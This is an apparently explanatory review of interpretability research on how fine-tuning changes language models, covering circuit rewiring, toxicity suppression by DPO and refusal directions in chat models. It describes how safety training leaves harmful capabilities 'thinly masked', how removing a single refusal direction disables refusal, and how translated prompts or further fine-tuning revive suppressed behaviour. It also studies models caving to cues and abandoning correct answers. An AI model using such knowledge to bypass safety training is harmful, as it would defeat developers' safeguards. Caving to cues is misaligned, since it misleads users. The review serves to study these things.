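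Strengthening existing heads mattered most. After three passes, the original circuit came within 2.2 of the newly found circuit's score of 11.50. After a hundred passes, it came within 0.41 of the new circuit's 26.65. Fine-tuning also strengthened heads that make the right name less likely, although they work against the training objective.

When Chhabra and colleagues trained the model on sentences with the wrong ending, such as "Mark gave flowers to Mark", the gap fell to −11.06 within five passes. Most of the change was in the same circuit, but the name movers now promoted the repeated name and suppressed the right one, while heads that had suppressed the right name now suppressed the repeated one. So a circuit can keep its components even when they reverse their function. Retraining on correct sentences restored a circuit much like the original.

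### When the connections change

GPT-2 small already gets about 98% of these name sentences right before any fine-tuning. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, argue that testing on such tasks favours the view that fine-tuning only enhances mechanisms the model already has. They instead chose maths tasks that the pretrained models did badly. For example, full fine-tuning raised the accuracy of Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, from 18.3% to 79.2% on adding and subtracting numbers up to 300.

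Wang and colleagues described each circuit as a network of components (nodes) and the connections between them (edges). They used an automated method to estimate the effect of every edge from the model's gradients, and kept the strongest 5% of edges. At each training checkpoint, they counted the nodes and edges that had entered or left the circuit, as a share of the original number of each. Edges changed two to three times as much as nodes. The pattern held for LoRA and full fine-tuning, and in three model families. They conclude that fine-tuning builds new circuits mainly by reconnecting existing components.

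Part of that ratio comes from how nodes and edges are counted. A node stays in the circuit as long as one of its edges does, so nodes will normally change less than edges, even if the edges change at random. But the edge changes helped predict where training was most useful, so they were not just noise. When Wang and colleagues gave a higher LoRA rank to the five layers whose edges had changed most, accuracy on the same sums reached 82.7%, compared with 77.5% when they gave it to five random layers.

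This doesn't directly contradict the box study. Prakash and colleagues removed whole heads and left every connection between the remaining 72 heads open, so their faithfulness test could not have detected rewiring among them. When they searched for the circuit again in Goat, the four groups connected in the same order as before, but this comparison is much coarser than counting individual edges.

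Task difficulty does not fully explain circuit changes either. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked circuits during full fine-tuning of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. The circuits moved substantially even on tasks the models had already mastered, including some with 100% starting accuracy, though less than on unfamiliar tasks. Attention components changed much more than MLP blocks. Their measure adds up the changes in every edge's effect, so it can count a circuit as having moved when it has only grown stronger. But they also report that many important components were replaced.

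*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) studies anchoring, in which a number in the prompt pulls the model's estimate towards it. It reports that pretrained models and their instruction-tuned versions share many of their top 5% of edges, but that the ranking of individual edges changes. Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, compared four pairs of models on maths questions. After reinforcement learning, edges generally had stronger effects, and these effects were less concentrated in a few edges. The one pair trained with DPO showed weak or inconsistent changes.

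### How much does an overlap prove?

An overlap between two circuits means little when any two circuits in the model would overlap as much. Li and Subramani checked for this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), using six tasks and models from three families. They found circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks with two methods, the automated one that Wang and colleagues used and a newer one.

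With the first method, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing the circuits of other tasks. Circuits for different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, on a scale where 1 means identical. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23. The choice of method therefore affected which components were in a circuit more than the choice of task did.

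Circuits of neurons inside the MLP blocks were far more specific to their task. Removing a task's own neurons did 29.4 points more damage than removing those of other tasks. But these circuits varied from one example to the next. Typically, only about 4% of the neurons in one example's circuit were also in the circuits of at least half of the other examples, compared with 89% for heads and MLP blocks.

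These results weaken the evidence from stable nodes in the maths study, since general-purpose components would remain in the circuit whatever fine-tuning did. They weaken the box study's evidence less. In one model that Li and Subramani examined more closely, 14 of the 17 components shared by all six tasks were MLP blocks, while Prakash and colleagues compared only attention heads and also tested what information those heads carried. However, Prakash and colleagues used random sets of heads as their control, and the circuit for an unrelated task would have been a stricter control.

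In *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, Gupta and Gupta (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model in several ways and tested whether it followed a statement in the prompt that contradicted a fact it had memorised. In each trained model they examined, at least seven of the eight most important attention heads for this task were also among the top eight before training. As a control, they identified the most important heads for recalling facts from memory, and none were among those eight. Removing the heads for the conflict task also did little harm to recall.

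An activation direction for following the prompt, computed before the study's training began, reproduced 35% of the gain from DPO when added to the starting model. Subtracting it from a model after supervised training on conflicting statements lowered the rate of following the prompt to 27%, compared with 67% for a random direction. The 27% rate is below the starting model's, so the subtraction disrupted the behaviour as a whole and not just the part that training had added. The starting model had already been instruction-tuned, so the direction and heads may not date from pretraining.

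### A circuit that predates assistant training

In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) examined pretrained models to study "caving", their term for when a model abandons a correct multiple-choice answer because the prompt contains a cue such as "I think the answer is B." Researchers often blame caving on the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

In three of five models, resetting eight attention heads to the outputs they had without the cue reversed 69% to 92% of the answers the cue had changed, across four kinds of cue. Resetting random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%. To test whether assistant training had built this cue-following into the heads, Gupta and colleagues replaced the assistant's query and output weights for these heads, which help determine where a head attends and what it writes to the residual stream, with those of the pretrained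 model. This hardly changed how often the assistant caved to the cue. The pretrained models also followed cues in plain text, often more than the assistants did.

The copies covered only some of the weights, so assistant training may have changed other parts of the mechanism. The circuit also contributed only modestly to the models' free-form answers.

Later training did change how strongly the models responded to cues. The final reinforcement learning stage strengthened the response in 12 of 13 comparisons. Gupta and colleagues then swapped attention patterns in six middle layers between the models before and after that stage. For suggested answers, the swap moved each model 61% to 73% of the way to the other's level. One of the two model families failed a control test that the researchers had set in advance, because swapping some random sets of layers had a similar effect. Those sets included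 a layer with an important attention head from the circuit. Swapping new random sets without that layer had little effect, but the researchers chose this second control after seeing the first result.

A small amount of fine-tuning was enough to make the circuit affect answers in chat. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA on about 200 ordinary assistant examples without cues. In chat format, the resulting model caved at least as much as one trained on 939,000 examples. Fine-tuning on 200 code examples raised caving to about the same level, and resetting the same eight heads reversed 37% to 58% of the changed answers.

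One reason for the increase is that the pretrained model rarely answers correctly in chat format, so it has few correct answers to abandon. Gupta and colleagues partly controlled for this with a test that involved no training. They put the same eight turns of ordinary dialogue before each question, once with chat roles and once without them. On questions that the pretrained model answered correctly in both cases, it abandoned its correct answer 46% of the time with the roles and never without them.

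## When training suppresses a behaviour, is the mechanism behind it removed?

Developers often fine-tune a model to stop it from doing something, such as writing insults. If the insults stop, the training may have destroyed the mechanism that produced them, or left it in place but kept it from affecting the output. We can't tell which from the model's answers alone. Researchers who examined the internals of toy models in 2023 and GPT-2 medium in 2024 found the old mechanism largely intact. Later researchers agree that it survives but dispute how training suppresses it.

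### What counts as having a capability

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, began with a definition that doesn't depend on the model's final answer. They split each input x into an instruction and some data x_d, and write the right answer as f(x_d). A model M has the capability if, for every input with that instruction, a linear readout at some layer l gives the right answer:

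Readout_l(M(x)) = f(x_d)

A linear readout only computes weighted sums of the numbers at that layer, so if it produces the answer, the model must already have done most of the computation. The definition applies to a stated range of inputs, just as an 8-bit adder works only on numbers that fit in 8 bits. Jain and colleagues call it idealised and don't expect real models to meet it perfectly.

Under this definition, a model can have a capability that never shows in its answers. Training can therefore change every answer without removing the capability, as long as a readout can still recover the old answer from a middle layer.

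Fine-tuning can build on an old capability by applying a transformation to its output. The capability is strongly relevant to the new task if the result is correct for everything the task could include, and weakly relevant if the result is correct on the training examples but not in general. For example, if the task is to continue a film review in the same spirit, recognising sentiment is strongly relevant. Spotting words like "not" is only weakly relevant, because a favourable review can also call a film "not bad". When the capability is weakly relevant, Jain and colleagues call the transformation a wrapper. They could often trace it to particular neurons or layers in the second half of the model.

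### A model that counts the wrong letter

To test this, Jain and colleagues needed models whose capabilities they knew in advance. They made some with Tracr, a tool that translates a short program directly into transformer weights. One was a three-layer model that counts the letter "a" in a string. They also trained small transformers, with about 3 million weights, on strings from an artificial grammar, a set of rules for building strings by repeatedly replacing symbols. These models learned to count letters and find their positions, so their capabilities came from training, as in an ordinary language model.

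Jain and colleagues then fine-tuned the compiled model to count "b" instead. In some of the training strings, the number of b's exceeded the number of a's by a fixed amount q. On those strings, the model can get the right answer by counting the b's, or it can use a shortcut and keep counting the a's, then add q. With q = 3, both methods give 7 for a string with 4 a's and 7 b's. For a string with 4 a's and 9 b's, the shortcut still gives 7 instead of 9.

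The table shows the accuracy at counting b's after fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.01:

| Training strings with the fixed difference | Accuracy with the difference | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 98.8% |
| 50% | 99.4% | 95.9% |
| 80% | 99.6% | 97.0% |
| 90% | 98.5% | 39.3% |
| 100% | 98.3% | 0.2% |

When every training string had the fixed difference, the model appeared to have learned to count b's, but it failed almost completely on strings without that difference. Its attention head still attended to the a's and almost ignored the b's. When a fifth of the training strings lacked the fixed difference, the model learned to count b's properly. At a learning rate of 0.001, however, it relied on the shortcut even when half the training strings lacked the difference, with an accuracy of 90.9% on strings that had it and 2.3% on strings that didn't.

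The grammar-trained models behaved similarly. When pretraining had rarely included counting b's, fine-tuning only on strings with the fixed difference produced 100% accuracy on strings with the difference and 0% on strings without it. Even a model that already counted b's correctly 99.9% of the time fell to 19.6% on strings without the difference. When a fifth of the fine-tuning strings lacked the difference, the same kind of model stayed at 100%.

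### Pruning, probing and further training

Jain and colleagues first looked for the old counting mechanism by pruning, which means deleting parts of a network. They used the model's gradients to estimate which neurons did most to stop it from counting a's. In grammar-trained models that relied on the shortcut, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the ability to count a's, while accuracy at counting b's fell. In the compiled model, deleting a single weight raised accuracy at counting a's by more than 60%. This only worked after training on strings with the fixed difference, where they expected a wrapper. Deleting a weight is unlikely to create the ability to count, so most of the counting mechanism must have survived.

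They also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, on the output of each layer. In most of the fine-tuned models, the probes could find the number of a's about as well as before, and at similar layers. Accuracy dropped only when the old capability was weakly relevant and they used the higher of the two learning rates.

Finally, they trained the models to count a's again, at a lower learning rate than before. The models recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps if the old capability was strongly relevant to counting b's, and in about 3,000 if it was weakly relevant. A control model that had originally learned to count b's took about 4,500 steps to learn to count a's, and it needed a higher learning rate. Recovering the weakly relevant, wrapped capability therefore took only about a third fewer steps than learning a new one. The paper's summary, which mentions "only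 a few gradient steps", suggests a faster recovery than these results show.

Deliberately training models to give wrong answers didn't remove the capability either. Jain and colleagues trained them to report the number of b's when asked for the number of a's, and further training reversed this about as quickly.

The suppression could also depend on the wording of the request. In another experiment, three instruction tokens all meant "count", but pretraining used two of them only for a's. After fine-tuning on b's with the third token, the model could no longer count a's with that token. It still counted a's perfectly with the other two, provided pretraining had included enough counting of b's. Jain and colleagues compare this to a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do something its safety training was meant to prevent.

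### When fine-tuning does destroy the mechanism

After fine-tuning the compiled counter at a learning rate of 0.1, Jain and colleagues could not revive its original capability. Another compiled model shows how much the learning rate matters. Its program sorts the letters in a string and then reads off the fifth largest, and they fine-tuned it to read off a letter of a different rank:

| Learning rate | Accuracy on the new task | Original sorting step |
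|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 91.1% | Preserved |
| 0.001 | 28.5% | Distorted |
| 0.01 | 52.6% | Distorted |
| 0.1 | 99.3% | Distorted |

At the lowest rate, the model kept sorting and changed only what it read from the sorted result. At the middle rates, training damaged the sorting step without producing a good replacement. At the highest rate, the original sorting step was gone, but the model did the new task almost perfectly, so it must have learned another method.

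Jain and colleagues deliberately studied only fine-tuning at learning rates 10 to 1,000 times lower than in pretraining, which they describe as common practice. The claim that fine-tuning leaves old capabilities in place is therefore partly limited to small learning rates.

### A check on children's stories

Jain and colleagues also tested their conclusions on text closer to natural language. They trained 91-million-parameter models on TinyStories, simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with labels such as "Dialogue" or "Twist", and then fine-tuned the models to stop writing twists.

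After fine-tuning on stories without twists, models asked for a story with a twist still wrote one 44% or 69% of the time, depending on the learning rate. Jain and colleagues reduced this to 12% by also including training examples in which the prompt asked for a twist but the story had none. A control model that had never seen a twist in pretraining also wrote one 12% of the time.

They then trained all these models on stories with twists. After 30 steps, the two models that had been at 12% after fine-tuning wrote twists in 44% and 56% of their stories, compared with 31% for the control. After 3,000 steps, the control had caught up. Nearly all the reported percentages are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests that each is based on about 16 stories, so they are weak evidence. The models' prediction error on stories with twists is better evidence. In the fine-tuned models, it fell within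 30 to 300 steps to a level the control never reached. Probes could also still detect twists in the fine-tuned models' activations almost as well as before.

Based on these results, Jain and colleagues warned that if safety training only adds a wrapper, developers could remove it by accident when they fine-tune the model on a seemingly unrelated task. Their experiments didn't test this directly, because the further training always taught the suppressed behaviour itself. Their warning was also about losing a safeguard, a narrower effect than the broad misbehaviour researchers reported in 2025.

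### How preference training made GPT-2 less toxic

Lee and colleagues studied suppression in a model that had learned from ordinary text. They used DPO to make GPT-2 medium less toxic, then looked for the parts that had produced toxic language. In symbols, their weighted sum for an MLP block is:

MLP(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + m₄₀₉₆v₄₀₉₆, where mᵢ = σ(x · kᵢ)

Each neuron has a key kᵢ, a value vector vᵢ and an activation mᵢ. Training can suppress a toxic value vector by changing the vector itself or by keeping its activation low.

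To find toxic value vectors, Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe on about half a million online comments labelled for toxicity. The probe classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. They then picked the 128 value vectors closest in direction to the probe. One in layer 19 makes swear words more likely, and one in layer 12 does the same for words like "delusional" and "arrogant". Subtracting the layer 19 vector from the residual stream at the last layer lowered the toxicity of the model's text from 0.453 to 0.305, on a scale from 0 to 1.

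The DPO training used 24,576 pairs of continuations to sentences from Wikipedia. GPT-2 generated the preferred continuation normally and the rejected one while the probe steered it towards toxicity. Training stopped improving after about 6,700 pairs. On 1,199 prompts that tend to produce extremely toxic text, average toxicity fell from 0.453 to 0.208, and the model became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. Yet the weights barely changed, with cosine similarities above 0.99 between their values before and after training, and the toxic value vectors were practically unchanged.

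The activations of those vectors had fallen. Lee and colleagues found that training had shifted the residual stream in a consistent direction across prompts. The shifted stream matched the toxic neurons' keys less well, so those neurons added less of their value vectors to it.

The shift came from tiny changes to value vectors in earlier layers. Most of these vectors had moved in the opposite direction to the shift, because in GPT-2 the function σ gives slightly negative outputs for negative inputs (an input of −1 gives about −0.16). Most neurons are inactive on any given prompt, so the model multiplies their value vectors by a small negative number, which reverses the direction of the change. Each neuron contributes very little, but there are 77,824 of them in the 19 layers before the vector that promotes swear words.

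The published version of the study adds Llama-2-7B, whose toxicity fell from 0.359 to 0.138. Its weights also barely changed, but Lee and colleagues didn't find the same pattern of shifts in earlier layers. Each activation in Llama-2 is the product of two terms, one of which acts as a gate, and both terms fell for the toxic vectors. Training thus left the toxic vectors in both models but reduced their activation in different ways. Lee and colleagues could restore all of GPT-2's toxicity and part of Llama-2's, which shows that the vectors still worked.

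These changes don't look like the wrappers that Jain and colleagues found, which were concentrated in a few neurons or layers. Lee and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the difference comes from DPO's reference model, which discourages large changes. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such constraint, so it may make large changes in one place.

### How much of the effect runs through toxic neurons?

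The explanation that Lee and colleagues gave for GPT-2 implies that toxicity fell because the toxic neurons became less active. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested this in four models. Andrew Lee, the lead author of the earlier study, is also an author of this one. They took each model as it was before DPO and set only its 256 most toxic neurons to their average activations after DPO. If those neurons explained the effect, this should have reduced toxicity about as much as DPO did:

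| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | Only the 256 neurons changed | Share of DPO's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% |

The GPT-2 scores differ from those of the earlier study partly because Yang and colleagues used a different program to rate toxicity. An earlier workshop paper, *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, put the share at 31.8%, but it measured how much less the toxic neurons wrote along the direction of a toxicity probe rather than the toxicity of the text.

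In GPT-2, the 256 toxic neurons are only 0.26% of the total but account for nearly a quarter of the reduction in toxicity. The rest must come from elsewhere. One possible source is the shift Lee and colleagues found, which stays in the residual stream and so could make toxic words less likely directly, as well as by quietening the toxic neurons.

Yang and colleagues found that DPO slightly changed activations across all the MLP neurons. After training, between 52% and 58% of neurons contributed less along the toxicity direction and the rest contributed more. Toxicity fell because the reductions outweighed the increases. A neuron's contribution can fall if, for example, its value vector points towards toxicity and it becomes less active, or its vector points away from toxicity and it becomes more active. A slightly negative activation reverses a vector's effect, so even an "anti-toxic" neuron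 can add some toxicity, which shrinks as its activation moves closer to zero. In GPT-2, about 90% of the neurons with reductions had negative activations before training. This fits the earlier finding that nearly inactive neurons account for much of the change.

Yang and colleagues took all the neurons whose toxic output fell after DPO and set them to their post-DPO activations. This lowered toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral, and almost as much in Llama and Gemma. The result is partly built into the test, because of how they chose the neurons. A second experiment is more convincing because it used no information from the DPO models. They took the 55% of neurons most closely aligned with the toxicity probe and changed each activation by 1%, in whichever direction should reduce toxicity. In all four models, toxicity fell at least as far as with DPO, although the models became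 somewhat worse at continuing Wikipedia sentences. Tiny changes across many neurons can therefore reduce toxicity as much as DPO does, though DPO may not work in exactly this way.

The new analysis corrects the account of how DPO reduces toxicity but supports the claim that the underlying mechanism survives. Yang and colleagues also found a cosine similarity of 0.99 between the value vectors before and after DPO. They describe the harmful capabilities as "merely thinly masked".

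*Alignment is Localized* (2025) reports that copying activations from one layer of a preference-trained model into the base model reproduces the effect of the training, and that a few directions in those activations account for nearly all of it. This is compatible with weight changes that are spread widely, because a layer's activations can include the combined result of changes in all earlier layers, and thousands of small changes can add up to a shift in one direction.

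Toxicity may also involve more than one direction. When Yang and colleagues used three directions in GPT-2 instead of one, they found that the same neuron could reduce toxicity along one direction while increasing it along another. Whether they classify a neuron as adding or reducing toxicity therefore depends on the single direction they chose.

### Do these results apply to current models?

In a toy model, researchers can know what a capability is and exactly where it starts out, but toy models are very unlike language models. Jain and colleagues had to add random noise to the compiled models' weights to make training stable, because so many of the weights were zero. The grammar-trained models had only a handful of tasks, each with its own instruction. In a large language model, nobody can write down the function f for "being insulting", and thousands of overlapping capabilities may use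 the same neurons. The counting experiments show that fine-tuning can hide a capability behind a small wrapper, but they can't show how often this happens in large models.

*Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) introduces a method that aims to erase toxic features instead of bypassing them, and reports consistent behaviour in GPT-2 and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma. It used these models because researchers can examine small models thoroughly, which is also why they remain popular for this work.

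In the four-model toxicity comparison, the small weight changes and surviving value vectors found in GPT-2 also appeared in the other three models, which have up to 8 billion parameters. The share of the effect that ran through the most toxic neurons varied widely and was highest in GPT-2. Size alone doesn't explain the variation, since the share was much higher in Mistral-7B than in the smaller Gemma-2-2B. All four models learned from the same narrow set of artificial pairs, whereas companies train their assistants on many behaviours at once.

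Behaviour in larger models provides some evidence too. *TuCo* (2025), which proposes a way to measure how much fine-tuning contributes to each response of a multi-billion-parameter model, describes earlier work that translated prompts into languages with little text online. This brought back abilities that fine-tuning had weakened, but also made harmful answers more likely. The result resembles that of the counting model that answered correctly when it received a different instruction token. It suggests that fine-tuning had left the old behaviour available in contexts that its data didn't cover, although tests of behaviour can't show which mechanism produced it. Studies of refusal have since looked for that mechanism inside chat models.

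## How much of safety training rests on a few directions?

Safety training should change a model's response to some requests and leave the rest alone, even though the model uses the same weights for all of them. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, examined how a weight update does this. In the same year, other researchers found a single activation direction that largely governs whether a chat model refuses. Later studies found more structure behind refusal, but their results are mixed on how much of it was already present after pretraining.

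### An artificial language with unsafe requests

Whether a request is unsafe often depends on the combination of its verb and object. "Design a bomb" is unsafe, but "design a cycle" and "provide the history of bombs" are fine. Jain and colleagues built an artificial language with the same property. Each input has two task tokens, which act as verbs, and a string of text tokens, which acts as the object. Each task token stands for a fixed function that replaces each token with another, and the model has to apply both functions to the string.

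An artificial grammar produces two groups of strings. Some task tokens are safe with both groups and some are unsafe with both. The rest are unsafe with only one group, so the model has to use both the token and the group to identify unsafe inputs.

Jain and colleagues pretrained small transformers on this language and taught them to follow instructions. They then safety-trained the models to answer unsafe inputs with a single "null" token, which stands for stock phrases like "I can't assist", and to keep answering safe inputs normally. They compared supervised training, DPO and unlearning, which also lowers the probability of the unwanted answer.

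They repeated some measurements on Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B, using 500 safe and unsafe instructions in English. This is a looser test because they compared pretrained models with their chat versions, which differ by all of the assistant training, not only the safety training.

### An update that acts mainly on unsafe inputs

The analysis concentrated on the first weight matrix of the MLP blocks in the last two layers. Jain and colleagues split its update into rank-1 pieces. For a vector a that enters the matrix, the update adds:

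ΔW·a = σ₁(v₁·a)u₁ + σ₂(v₂·a)u₂ + …

Here each v is an input direction, each u an output direction and each σ a singular value. Jain and colleagues scaled every a to length 1 and calculated σ(v·a) for the 15 strongest pieces. The values were close to zero for safe inputs, but a few pieces were clearly active for unsafe inputs, especially after DPO or training at the higher of two learning rates. The update therefore mostly affects unsafe inputs, although the model uses the changed weights for every input.

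They also looked at where the update writes. A matrix can only produce outputs in the space that its output directions span. The safety update wrote mostly outside the old matrix's space, into combinations of neurons that the old matrix could hardly produce. Some of this would happen by chance. In a standard transformer, the first MLP matrix has about four times as many outputs as inputs, so at least three-quarters of the output dimensions lie outside its space. A random output direction of length 1 would have a component of about 0.87 there. A comparison with ordinary instruction tuning is better evidence, because that update stayed closer to the old space.

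This result fits poorly with the claim that fine-tuning only reuses old mechanisms. The update works through few directions, but it produces patterns of neuron activity that the old matrix could not. However, safety training introduced the null answer in this setup, so the toy models had no earlier refusal behavior to build on, whereas a language model's pretraining text contains many refusals.

The update separates the activations into two clusters, one for safe inputs and one for unsafe inputs. To measure this, Jain and colleagues took each activation's distance from the average unsafe activation and subtracted its distance from the average safe one, so the result is positive for an input in the safe cluster. The clusters were clearest in the deeper layers, in both the toy models and the Llama chat models. In the toy models, the unsafe cluster also stretched along one direction. The largest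 singular value of its covariance matrix, which describes how the activations spread out, made up nearly 62% of the sum of the singular values, compared with 12% for the safe cluster. Much of this difference may arise because the toy models gave every unsafe input the same answer.

### Scaling the update

If the update really is specific to unsafe inputs, making it larger or smaller should change the model's behaviour mainly on those inputs. Jain and colleagues tested this by multiplying the update by a number α:

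W_α = W_before + α·ΔW

Setting α = 0 gives the model before safety training, and α = 1 gives the safety-trained model. As α increased, the two clusters moved apart, while behaviour on safe inputs stayed essentially the same. Supervised safety training was the weakest of the three methods, but raising α above 1 made its refusals considerably more robust without reducing performance on safe inputs. Enlarging an update full of unrelated changes would probably have damaged other answers.

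The same specificity limits the protection. When unsafe inputs got past the safety training, their activations resembled those of safe inputs, so the update barely acted on them. This matches the earlier counting experiments, in which suppression depended on the wording of the request.

### One direction in 13 chat models

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied activations instead of weight updates. They used 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged the residual stream over a set of harmful requests and over a set of harmless ones, and took the difference:

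r = μ_harmful − μ_harmless

The same method produced one of the sentiment directions in GPT-2. In all 13 models, refusal of harmful requests depended on r, and adding r made the models refuse harmless requests as well. By these tests, r is necessary and sufficient for refusal. Arditi and colleagues also found that removing r usually had little effect on benchmark scores, except on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.

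Other work from 2024, by Wei and colleagues, traced safety behaviour to small sparse or low-rank regions of the weights.

As in the toxicity studies, a single direction in the activations doesn't imply a rank-1 change to the weights. The calculation of r also uses only the difference between two sets of requests, so r could represent "this is harmful", "I should decline" or a mixture of the two. Arditi and colleagues list this uncertainty among the limitations of their study.

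### Did the direction exist before safety training?

Pretrained models refuse many harmful requests even before chat training. Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B refused 48% on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions. Qwen and Gemma were trained after the release of ChatGPT, so they may have learned to refuse from chatbot transcripts on the web. That is unlikely for LLaMA 1, whose web data predates ChatGPT, yet it still refused about half the time. A comment under the post *base llms refuse too* reports a rate of 13% for Pythia 12B, another model with older training data. These rates depend heavily on the prompt. When it began with a description of a helpful assistant, Pythia refused every harmful request, often by claiming that it was unable to help.

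A pretrained model can refuse without using the same mechanism as its chat version, so researchers also compared their refusal directions. Arditi and colleagues found that the chat version's direction was already present in the activations of four pretrained models. In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, it also controlled the pretrained model's refusals. In LLaMA 1 7B, adding it increased refusals, but the model's own refusals didn't depend on it in the same way.

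Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, tested the reverse case, taking a direction from the pretrained model and using it in the trained ones. In the Llama-3.1-8B family, the pretrained model's direction had very low cosine similarity with the later ones. The table shows how often three models refused harmless requests when Du and colleagues added a direction to their activations:

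| Model | No direction added | Its own direction | The pretrained model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 1% | 59% | 59% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 1% | 100% | 85% |
| Meta's chat version | 0% | 100% | 8% |

Du and colleagues conclude that the refusal direction changes during training and transfers poorly from pretrained to trained models. They report the same for Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B. The 85% in the table is an exception, although the pretrained direction had little effect on that model's refusal of harmful requests. By contrast, training barely changed the direction for whether a statement is true. On six sets of statements, the pretrained model's truth direction steered the trained models about as well as their own did.

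The two sets of results are compatible. If a pretrained model refuses when researchers add the chat version's direction, its later layers can already turn that direction into a refusal. The low similarity suggests that harmful requests do not yet move the pretrained model's activations far along it. Safety training may therefore mostly connect harmful requests to a way of refusing that the pretrained model already has. The supervised model offers some support for this. The Allen Institute for AI trained it separately from Meta's chat version, starting from the same pretrained model, yet its direction made Meta's version refuse 98% of harmless requests. Another possible explanation is that the two training sets contained similar refusals.

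Not every pretrained model has a usable refusal direction. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, followed OLMo 2 1B through its published training stages. The pretrained version rarely refused, and its mean-difference direction had almost no effect on refusal. The version after supervised fine-tuning had a working direction. After preference training and reinforcement learning, the direction influenced refusal more but pointed almost the same way. This is one small model, and larger ones may learn more about refusal from pretraining.

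Pretraining can affect safety training without the effect showing up immediately. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared six versions of a model that differed in the last part of their pretraining. They refused harmful requests at similar rates after the same supervised fine-tuning, but their refusal rates diverged after the same DPO training. The F statistic, which compares differences between versions with differences between repeated runs, rose from 3.3 to 16.4. Models that behave similarly after one stage of training may therefore still differ internally.

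### Why refusal might end up in one direction

Harmful requests cover many topics, so it is surprising that one direction could govern the response to all of them. Labunets proposes that this is possible because many refusals start with the same words, such as "I'm sorry", and the rest of a model's response to a harmful request depends heavily on the first token.

Training pushes the activation in the last layer towards the vector for the correct next token, and away from a weighted average of the vectors for the tokens the model currently predicts. If every refusal starts with the same token, all the examples share the push towards that token's vector, whatever their topic. Labunets shows that the stable rank of the first-token targets is 1 / f, where f is the share of refusals that start with the most common token. The stable rank is therefore 1 if all 80 refusals in a dataset begin with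 "I", and 4 if they are divided equally among four first tokens.

The measurements in OLMo 2 1B partly match this account. Relative to the average harmless activation, the activations for harmful requests had a stable rank of about 1 to 3, and the changes from a simulated training step on the refusals had a similar stable rank. But the main direction of those changes had an average cosine similarity of only 0.56 with the refusal direction in the layer Labunets used to find it.

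To test the effect of the openings, Labunets fine-tuned the chat version to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, varying the number of different first tokens in the refusals from 1 to 16. More varied openings raised the stable rank of the activations, and refusal depended less on the single mean-difference direction. This suggests that refusal can seem to have one direction partly because its training data is repetitive. However, every run started from a model that had already learned to refuse, so the results don't show what would happen if the refusals were varied from the start.

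### Several directions with a shared core

A mean difference yields one direction by construction, even if others would work too. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradients to search for directions instead. They looked for ones that made refusal steadily more likely as they added more, and whose removal affected refusal but not answers to harmless requests. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found whole regions of such directions, which they call cones:

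r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ ≥ 0

The vectors b are orthogonal, and any combination of them with non-negative coefficients also controls refusal. These combinations form a cone, and the largest cones had five dimensions.

Directions at right angles can still affect each other, because later layers combine them. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore required that intervening on one direction not change how the model uses the other across layers. Several refusal directions passed this stricter test, so these models appear to have more than one mechanism for refusing.

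One possible division is between recognising harm and declining to answer. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) describes two studies that found this division. Yeo and colleagues (2025) reported that models encode harm and refusal in separate sets of features, and Zhang and Sun (2026) separated a direction for detecting harm from one for carrying out refusal. The division could help explain the mixed results from pretrained models, since a model could recognise harm before it learns to decline.

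Joad and colleagues also calculated a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The kinds included refusals of hate speech, requests too vague to answer, tasks the model could not do, and questions that treated the model as a person. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of directions had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and some were almost at right angles. Directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to those for vague or impossible requests. The similarities may be somewhat too high, because ten of the 11 directions were calculated using the same pool of harmless prompts for comparison.

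Yet adding almost any of the directions had the same effect on refusal rates, raising them for harmful and harmless prompts alike, usually to above 90%. Differences between directions are hard to see at such high rates, but Joad and colleagues report a similar trade-off at lower steering strengths. The direction for incomplete requests was an exception in Qwen-7B, where it left both rates at about 50%, the same as without steering.

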